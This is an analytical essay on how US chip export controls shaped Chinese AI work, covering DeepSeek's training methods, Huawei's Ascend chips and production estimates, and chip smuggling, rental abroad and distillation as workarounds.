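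Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the total, but the compute used for one of the excluded experiments is easy to estimate. To check its 8-bit method, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. DeepSeek-V2 has 21 billion active parameters, so the two runs would have taken about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 percent of V3's pre-training compute, to test a single technique. The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final run with a known recipe, but it is of little use for estimating what a company would need to spend to develop that recipe.

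### Which methods the controls explain

It is hard to judge from DeepSeek's history whether it would have pursued these methods without the controls, because High-Flyer founded the company after the controls began in October 2022. The best available evidence is whether a method addresses a weakness that only the restricted chip had, and whether people with unrestricted chips were already using the method.

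| Method | What it mainly saves | Earlier or unrestricted use | Connection to the H800's slow links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Calculation | Google, from 2017 | None, and it adds traffic |
| Latent attention | Memory | Google had other methods with the same aim | None |
| 8-bit training | Calculation and memory | Nvidia's software; Inflection AI, 2023 | Weak |
| Four-server limit | Traffic between servers | DeepSeek-V2 had a similar limit | Partial |
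| DualPipe | Waiting time | Builds on several published schedules | Partial |
| Avoiding tensor parallelism | Traffic within a server | An ordinary option for any lab | Direct |

Mixture of experts, the method that saved the most computation, has the weakest connection to the H800. Google researchers had published large versions of it by 2021, before the controls. It relies heavily on the links between chips, which Nvidia had slowed down in the H800, so a lab whose main problem was bandwidth would have had a good reason to choose a dense model instead. DeepSeek evidently thought saving computation was more important, as might any lab paying for its own chips.

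DeepSeek invented latent attention, which saves memory, but the H800 had as much memory as the H100. The method makes long conversations cheaper to serve on any chip. Google researchers had earlier reduced the key-value cache in a different way, by letting several attention heads share the same keys and values.

Eight-bit training also has American precedents. Nvidia built an 8-bit format for training into the H100 and supplied software for it, and the American company Inflection AI said in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 this way on 5,000 H100s. DeepSeek added the small groups and the more precise running totals. These deal with a flaw in the whole generation of chips, including the H100, so American rules did not cause it. Zhao and colleagues claim only that no large open model had used 8-bit training before V3.

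DeepSeek took another technique, multi-token prediction, from researchers at Meta. V3 learns to predict the next two tokens instead of just one, and DeepSeek can use the second prediction as a guess that the model then checks. The guess is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, which lets V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast, a speedup that any company with customers would want.

The case for redirection is stronger for the methods that manage communication. The four-server limit, which Zhao and colleagues present as an answer to the H800's constraints, would also have been useful on an H100. It takes advantage of links within a server being faster than links between servers, and they are about four times as fast on an H800 and nine times as fast on an H100. The restriction probably affected details such as how many experts a token could use on each server without a slowdown. Similarly, DualPipe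 hides traffic that mostly runs between servers, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that it helps even when there is little communication to hide. Only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism and some of the memory-saving work it required clearly follow from the slower NVLink.

### The shortage of chips

DeepSeek's shortage of chips may have mattered more than their quality, because a shortage gives a lab a reason to save computation of every kind. DeepSeek designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints."

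With 16,384 chips and the same efficiency, V3's pre-training would have taken about a week instead of 54 days. DeepSeek could have used the time saved to train a much larger model or test more ideas at full scale. Zhao and colleagues explain that full-scale experiments were too expensive, so the team tested each technique on small models before combining them all in one large run. Their paper, which people cite as evidence of successful adaptation, is therefore also evidence of slowing. The A100s were only a partial substitute because they are slower and lack the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used to train V3.

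Liang had made the same complaint before V3 came out. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". If so, compute was worth more to DeepSeek than its market price, and the company had a stronger reason to save it than a rival that could buy more. This is the best argument that the controls pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency in general, and it fits methods like the mixture of experts, which save calculation but do not help with slow links.

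It is unclear from this argument how strongly the controls pushed DeepSeek toward efficient methods. High-Flyer had built a low-cost cluster before the controls, and ChinaTalk credits DeepSeek with starting a price war in China by charging very little for its models, which only makes sense for a company with low costs. Without the controls, DeepSeek would probably still have built some kind of efficient mixture-of-experts model, though with more chips it would probably have built a bigger one.

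### Sparse attention and other changes by late 2026

DeepSeek released V4, its next major design, in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can read up to a million tokens at once, enough for a long session of computer work or a large collection of documents. At that length, V3's cache would take 70 gigabytes, and V3 would have to compare every new token with a million earlier ones.

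*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its new models, describes two kinds of attention layer that reduce this work. In one kind, the model merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, quickly scores the merged entries for relevance, and attends only to the highest-scoring ones and the most recent tokens. In the other, it merges many more tokens into each entry but attends to all the merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much calculation per token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10 percent as much cache. V4-Flash needs 10 percent as much calculation and 7 percent as much cache as V3.2.

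DeepSeek has also tried to compress the text itself. In October 2025 it published DeepSeek-OCR, an experimental model that stores pages of text as images. When the image used a tenth as many tokens as the text, the model read back about 97 percent of the text correctly. At a twentieth, accuracy fell to about 60 percent.

*DeepSeek-V4* explains the new attention layers by the fact that models now solve hard problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and ordinary attention takes a great deal of computation on long texts. Every lab has this problem, so the explanation doesn't depend on export controls. High-bandwidth memory is a more plausible link, because it is itself under export control. Ferreira (2026), in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, reports that V4.1 Flash, released in October, uses a quarter of the high-bandwidth memory and an eighth of the solid-state storage.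 But memory is a bottleneck outside China too. Zhao and colleagues put the growth in language models' memory needs at more than 1,000 percent a year, while the capacity of high-bandwidth memory grows by less than 50 percent.

The *Kimi Linear* report from Moonshot, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, introduced a somewhat different method called Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table. The model updates the table after each token, so a long text takes no more memory than a short one. Because the table can lose details, Moonshot also keeps some ordinary attention layers. Most of the attention layers in Kimi K3 use the new method, with a table of 128 by 128 numbers for each head, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

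K3 came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. According to the company's announcement (Kimi, 2026), these and other changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient with training compute as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Moonshot used the savings to train K3 further rather than to reduce its compute use. Codepointer describes a huge programme of reinforcement learning in which the model practised tasks in 51 million simulated computers.

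### Better chips, different designs

Scarcity explains less about V4 and Kimi K3, because both companies seem to have had better chips by then. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), the researcher Will DePue looked for traces of the random numbers with which each model's training began, since their pattern depends on the chip that generated them. The traces in V3 and Kimi K2 match the H800's generation, as their makers had said. Those in V4 and K3 match Blackwell, a newer generation that Nvidia may not sell to China without a licence. The match does not prove that Blackwell chips did the rest of the training, or show where the chips were. But American officials had already said that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented computing abroad, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia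 Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

The designs changed along with the chips. V4 drops the limit on how many servers a token can be sent to. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes this to a redesign of how work is divided among chips and does not mention new hardware, but the change makes sense if the chips had faster links. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems that connect at least 64 chips with fast links, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a company designing for chips with slow links.

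The four-server limit was like a gin for Indian cotton, because it adapted the work to the input that was still available. The mixture of experts was more like a magnet that needs less dysprosium, because it reduced the amount of the scarce input needed. DeepSeek and Moonshot still build mixtures of experts, and Moonshot's K3 also uses a version of latent attention in some of its layers.

V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same rule of thumb, three times as much as V3's. At the pace Ansari gives for leading systems, training compute would have grown about sixfold in those 16 months. The comparison is rough, because labs now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, but it suggests that DeepSeek's training runs grew more slowly than those of leading systems. *DeepSeek-V4* itself puts the model three to six months behind the best American ones in reasoning.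 ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which discusses leaked minutes of Liang's remarks, still describes hardware limits as unavoidable for a Chinese lab.

DeepSeek is also preparing to depend less on Nvidia. It has published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It also plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026).

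### Did American labs adopt the same methods?

American labs use the same general methods, and in some cases they used them first. Google announced in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts, ten months before DeepSeek released V3. Meta switched from dense models to mixtures of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025 and trained the largest of them with 8-bit numbers. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token and stores most of its parameters in about four bits each. DeepSeek may have influenced the Meta and OpenAI models, which came out after V3, but Google's example shows that a company with plenty of chips could reach the same design without DeepSeek's influence.

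There is less evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adopted DeepSeek's own inventions. OpenAI's gpt-oss reduces its cache by sharing keys and values, an older method than DeepSeek's latent attention. The three companies publish little about how their best models work, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use latent attention or were trained with anything like DualPipe.

American labs had a motive to adopt DeepSeek's methods, because a method that gets more out of every chip is worth most to the company with the most chips. DeepSeek also published its methods and much of its code for anyone to use. Chinese labs have built on American work too. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention extends a method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a way of adjusting parameters that the American programmer Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Moonshot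 adapted for large models the following year.

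## Huawei's chips and the models trained on them

DeepSeek and Moonshot changed their methods but kept training on Nvidia's chips. Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company in Shenzhen, offers Chinese developers a way to stop using Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend chips are the leading Chinese alternative, and by June 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

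Huawei announced the first of its Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States blacklisted the company in May 2019, so the controls did not start the line. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips, manufactured them until another American rule cut Huawei off in 2020. The restrictions changed who could make Huawei's chips and, from 2022, how many Chinese companies wanted to buy them.

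### Printing chips without the best machines

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot buy them. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker and Huawei's main supplier, has older machines that use 193-nanometre light. To get fine enough detail, SMIC prints a single layer in several passes, and each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors.

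Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, compared Huawei with Nvidia in 2026. It reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030, because SMIC and TSMC are both improving.

Defects also limit the size of SMIC's chips. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies (separate pieces of silicon) without any is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 18 percent of dies would work at 665 square millimetres, roughly the size used in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025. About 35 percent would work at 400 square millimetres,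 roughly the size used in its successor, the Ascend 950. By this estimate, shrinking the dies doubled the amount of working silicon from each wafer. SMIC's real defect rate is not public, and manufacturers can use some defective dies by switching off the faulty parts, but Epoch AI also thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working ones.

Huawei could use large dies in the 910C because TSMC made many of them, which Huawei obtained through another company despite the ban. Epoch AI rates chips by how many operations they can do compared with Nvidia's H100, the top chip of 2022. On that scale, a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 about 0.5. Moving production to China seems to have substantially reduced each chip's raw speed, although the 950 has faster links and can use 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C cannot.

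### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit for now. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Huawei used much of this stockpile in 2025. According to a teardown, the 910C contained memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix beside the TSMC dies, so Huawei's leading chip depended on foreign suppliers for its most important parts.

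Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, with memory from several sources:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
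| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and even that estimate may be too high. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was making such memory in volume yet. Huawei was shipping memory under its own name without saying who made it. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

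The 950PR is the clearest case of redirection in Huawei's hardware. A language model first processes the user's text, which takes a lot of calculation for each byte fetched from memory. It then generates its answer one token at a time, fetching its parameters and cache again for each token. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and gave it memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, half the bandwidth of the 910C's. It reserves scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which is better suited to the second stage. Nvidia sells a chip with nearly the same speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR, so the design makes sense even without a memory shortage. But Nvidia builds its main AI chips with high-bandwidth memory, while half of Huawei's production in 2026 lacks it.

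SMIC could probably supply dies for many more chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and assumes that Ascend chips need at most 20,000 of them. A standard wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, and each Ascend 950 needs two. Twenty thousand wafers a month would be enough for about six million chips a year if 35 percent of the dies worked, and for 1.7 million if only 10 percent did.

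### Joining 384 weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 48 servers with eight AI chips each, in 12 racks, plus four racks that hold only network switches. Each server has seven switch chips, and each of those connects to 16 larger switches, which connect to all 48 servers. The network has enough links for every chip to send data at full speed at the same time.

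In the H800 clusters that DeepSeek used, data moved several times more slowly between servers than within them. Zuo and colleagues report that in CloudMatrix, connections between servers have less than 3 percent lower bandwidth than connections within them and add less than a millionth of a second of delay. Optical fibre makes this possible over the distance between racks. Nvidia's comparable system of the time, the GB200 NVL72, fits 72 chips into one rack and connects them with copper.

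| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | about 300 petaflops | about 180 petaflops |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Total memory bandwidth | about 1,200 terabytes per second | about 580 terabytes per second |
| Link speed per chip, one way | 0.4 terabytes per second | 0.9 terabytes per second |
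| Power | about 560 kilowatts | about 145 kilowatts |

The figures for speed and power are estimates that SemiAnalysis published in April 2025. CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack to get 1.7 times the speed, and it needs 2.3 times as much electricity for each operation. China has been building power stations quickly, so it can probably supply the electricity. Memory is a bigger problem. To make up for its weak chips, CloudMatrix uses about twice as much high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's rack for the same speed, and that memory is the part Huawei finds hardest to get.

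The extra memory and links do suit mixture-of-experts models. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with one expert on each of 320 dies. Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with 1,850 for each H800 in DeepSeek's own service. Huawei's figure comes from a controlled test, while DeepSeek's is an average over real use, so the comparison favours Huawei. When Zuo and colleagues required each token to appear within 15 milliseconds instead of 50, output fell to 538 tokens per second. Still, the system can run a large model about as well as the restricted Nvidia chips did.

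It is less clear that the controls explain the design. Zuo and colleagues write that such a system takes several years to develop and that they began before mixture-of-experts models became common. Nvidia is also moving to larger groups of chips and plans one of 576 for 2028. But Nvidia's chips are powerful enough that it has had less reason to use thousands of optical parts, which draw power and fail more often than copper.

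Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can no longer let every chip send data to every other at full speed. It groups the chips into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and data moving between pods may have to wait. Programmers must again keep most of the traffic local, as DeepSeek did with its four-server limit. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system. In September 2026 it introduced a successor, the Atlas 960 (AP, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026), but the first Ascend 960 chips are not due until early 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026).

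### Leaving CUDA

Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a programming system with large libraries of tuned routines for common calculations. Most AI researchers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls these routines for them. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has an adapter for PyTorch. Zuo and colleagues call moving existing work to CANN "almost friction-free".

That may be true of standard models, but leading labs keep inventing calculations that no library has a routine for. DeepSeek had to write its own routines for latent attention and 8-bit training. To move to Ascend, a lab has to rewrite these routines for a different kind of processor, with less mature tools and fewer experienced people to ask. Poorly tuned software can waste most of a chip's speed. Epoch AI cites a test in which an Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens with one program for running models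 as with another.

Huawei has also used chip area to improve compatibility with CUDA. CUDA programs divide work into many small threads, while earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole row of numbers, which made them efficient but hard to program. The 950 has extra circuits for running threads, even though its dies are smaller than the 910C's.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei's CANN software could catch up with Nvidia's CUDA. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because the best AI labs kept finding and reporting its faults, and Chinese labs could now do the same for Huawei. British machine makers may have learned to handle Indian cotton in much the same way, by supplying mills that had no better fibre.

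### Training on Ascend

Training is a harder test of chips than running a finished model. Thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, a single failure can stop them all, and small numerical errors can build up until the model stops improving.

Huawei has completed a very large training run of its own on Ascend chips. Its report *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a dense 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 of the chips. By the rule of thumb applied to DeepSeek-V3, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro a year later.

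Huawei followed it with Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters, of which it uses 39 billion for each token. Like DeepSeek-V3, it has 256 experts per layer and picks eight. Its developers simulated many designs to find one that suited Ascend chips, then trained the model on about 6,000 of them. They report that it performs comparably to DeepSeek-R1 and that training reached 30 percent of the chips' peak speed. DeepSeek had measured 39 percent for V3 on its H800s. A gap of that size makes training significantly less efficient but still practical, at least for a team that can ask the chip's designers for help.

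Other developers have had more trouble. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a single training run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia and never released a model called R2. The failure delayed DeepSeek, though nobody outside the company knows by how much. It plans to try Huawei's chips again in 2027, to train V5. Z.ai, a Beijing lab, had more success with a smaller task. It announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend chips.

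Many more models are trained on other chips and then run on Ascend. DeepSeek-R1 is one, and V4-Pro is another. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, notes that a widely used open-source program for running models now supports V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips began by running strong models and that developers are only starting to train on them. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* that Chinese chips seriously compete with Nvidia in inference but not in training.

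The shift to Chinese hardware has therefore gone furthest in running models for customers. That still helps training indirectly, because each Ascend chip used to answer users' questions can free an Nvidia chip for research.

### How many chips?

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported target of 400,000 Ascend 910 chips for that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, used figures it considered very generous to Huawei.

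| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier report | 400,000 (reported target) | – | – | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5%, then 4%, then 2% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 report | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | under 4% in 2026 |

The Council described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate for 2025, but Epoch AI later settled on the same number. Forecasters had underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, partly because many of the parts came from abroad.

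The estimates agree much more closely on Huawei's share of computing power, because each Nvidia chip is so much more powerful than a Huawei chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips provide as much compute as 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips provide as much as 23 million H100s. The Council projects that Huawei's share will fall even as Huawei doubles its output, because Nvidia's chips keep improving and its sales keep growing.

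Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, but each chip needs two dies and is useless without memory. Tao cites SMIC's reported total of 1.12 million wafers a month as a sign of progress, but that total is measured in small wafers and is mostly for older kinds of chip. It is equivalent to about 500,000 of the larger wafers used for Ascend, and SemiAnalysis counts only 60,000 of those as advanced.

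The data are also uneven. Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's sales from the company's reported revenue, but for Huawei it has to combine outside analysts' estimates. Huawei's own revenue forecast offers a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expected sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Dividing those figures by Epoch AI's unit numbers gives an average price of about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. The lower price in 2026 would fit with half of that year's chips having cheaper memory.

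Forecasts for later years depend mostly on whether they include foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could also smuggle in ten times as much memory as China made for it, which Epoch AI considers implausible, the 2028 figure would rise to 11 percent. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory production would grow 18-fold and Huawei would make chips equivalent to between 12 and 18 million H100s, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

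As memory becomes more plentiful, the main limit moves back to SMIC's manufacturing process. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory over Huawei's Chinese supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from about 3 times to 9 times.

### Stacking chips instead of shrinking them

Huawei's long-term plan for getting around SMIC's limit is to stack two layers of circuits, a design it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimetre, and some signals travel a shorter distance. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41 percent less power. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because they run hotter and contain more defects, and Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend before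 2030.

American rules seem to have influenced Huawei's choice to stack circuits. Most machines for bonding the layers together are not under export control, and Epoch AI thinks this helped persuade Huawei that the plan was feasible. In 2025, China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 percent to 45 percent. But the method is not unique to restricted companies. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack circuits in 2028, two years before Huawei plans to do so in an AI chip, and with smaller transistors.

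### Beijing's own restrictions

The move to Ascend is partly the Chinese government's choice. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that state-funded data centres could no longer install foreign AI chips. After Washington agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200, shipments stalled while Beijing promoted Chinese hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Chinese companies waited a long time for permission to import the chips.

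American controls were not the only cause of the shortage in those months. But Beijing had let Nvidia supply about 90 percent of China's AI compute before the controls, and its later policy makes more sense for a country that fears being cut off again. China had wanted its own chip industry for years, but the American rules gave it a stronger reason to accept worse chips in the meantime. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

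By late November 2026, American policy was again the more immediate problem. Nvidia's shipments of H200-class chips had halted, and Washington had just restricted rented computing abroad. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the tighter rules to reduce the supply of chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

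### A protected market with too little to sell

Huawei's leaders say the controls helped them. Xu Zhijun, one of its chairmen, thanked the US government for enabling China's chip supply chain "to truly grow", according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*. His thanks are weak evidence, since Huawei would benefit if Washington concluded that the controls were pointless, but sales figures support his claim. Companies that once bought almost nothing but Nvidia chips now order billions of dollars' worth from Huawei. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to dominate that market. Without the controls, Huawei would have had to compete for these customers against Nvidia's much better chips.

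The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei has nevertheless hit a ceiling, and the production figures support that too. Some Chinese commentators agree about the cause. In the Global Times, Tao quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who says the most advanced lithography machines are still a bottleneck and expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time".

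These two accounts are compatible because they describe different controls. The limits on Nvidia's sales gave Huawei customers, while the limits on chipmaking machines and memory keep it from meeting their demand. Huawei can lead the Chinese market with less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output because that market is so short of chips. Restricting only finished chips would protect Huawei from competition without limiting its production. If the restrictions covered only machines and memory, Chinese labs would have more compute, and Huawei would have fewer customers to learn from. The United States has done both, so it has redirected Chinese demand towards a company that cannot meet it. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

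## Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied model outputs

The controls never cut Chinese labs off completely from American technology. Some restricted Nvidia chips reached China through other countries. Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and trained their models partly on the outputs of stronger American models.

Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied model outputs complicate most of the evidence from 2022 to 2026. If a lab had nearly all the chips it wanted, a strong or efficient model from that lab does not show that shortages are harmless or that they lead to efficiency. There are signs, for example, that DeepSeek and Moonshot used restricted Blackwell chips for V4 and Kimi K3. But smuggled chips can stop arriving at any time, so a lab that gets some of them may still economise as if it were short. What the evidence shows therefore depends on how much each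 route supplied.

### Diverted chips

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China. If they were all in racks like the GB200 NVL72, at about two kilowatts a chip, that would be roughly 750,000 chips with the computing power of 1.9 million H100s. If they were all H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, it would be about 1.1 million chips. Either way, the total computing power is higher than the 880,000 H100s' worth that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, though the diverted chips may have arrived over several years.

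Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan records the country a shipment goes to, while China records the country where the goods were made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's data and as an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. That gap proves little by itself, because ordinary servers fall into the same customs category and can legally take the same route. Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones. They estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

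That sum would buy about 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips at the usual eight per server. At two kilowatts a chip, they would need about 440 megawatts, less than a third of the estimated total. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes that these statistics miss, such as re-exports from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source. SemiAnalysis relies on private data for those routes and sells that data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the full estimate. Some of the $11 billion may also have been legal trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security began considering licences for H200-class chips case by case in January 2026, and a licensed server could look much like a smuggled one in these statistics.

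Nvidia has long disputed that diversion is a serious problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of it and pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. Systems that heavy could still be smuggled in shipping containers. More recently, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues think this shows that Nvidia knows how risky the shipments are, but new American rules require licences for those countries, so Nvidia might have stopped simply to comply with the law. The prices make it hard to believe that diversion was negligible, but the figure of 1.5 gigawatts is much less certain.

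### Chips rented abroad

Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed an American licence to receive advanced chips even at a site outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. It generally did not need a licence to use chips somebody else owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For the first four years of the chip controls, a Chinese lab could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not have bought there.

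Reliable totals for this rental are hard to find, but some labs clearly depended on it. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* forecasts that shutting off smuggling, unregulated rental and H200 sales would double the American lead in compute in 2027, from six times China's to twelve. This implies that those sources would otherwise supply about half of China's compute.

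Renting and smuggling can overlap. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore company Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips in a data centre in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese companies can use chips that never enter China, so an estimate of smuggling that counts only chips inside the country understates the access Chinese labs had.

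A lab that rents the same chips abroad can keep its methods, so renting offsets the restriction rather than redirecting research. But it does redirect money from Chinese data centres and chipmakers to data-centre operators in Southeast Asia. Without rentals, demand for Huawei's chips would have exceeded its supply by even more.

### Copying as a substitute for compute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already done part of the work. Suppose a lab wants to train its model on correct solutions to hard problems, but the model succeeds only once in 50 attempts. The lab has to run about 50 attempts for each usable solution. A stronger model that can already solve the problem may need only one. The lab still has to pre-train its own model and run it for customers, so distillation replaces only some of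 the compute it needs.

Copying model outputs, or distillation, also makes a lab look more efficient than it is. The reported cost of training a model covers the lab's own chips, but not the computation an American company used to produce the answers the model learned from. The Business Times describes low cost as a key advantage of Chinese developers that the crackdown on distillation puts at risk. If so, some of the efficiency that looks like innovation prompted by the restrictions came from American companies' computation.

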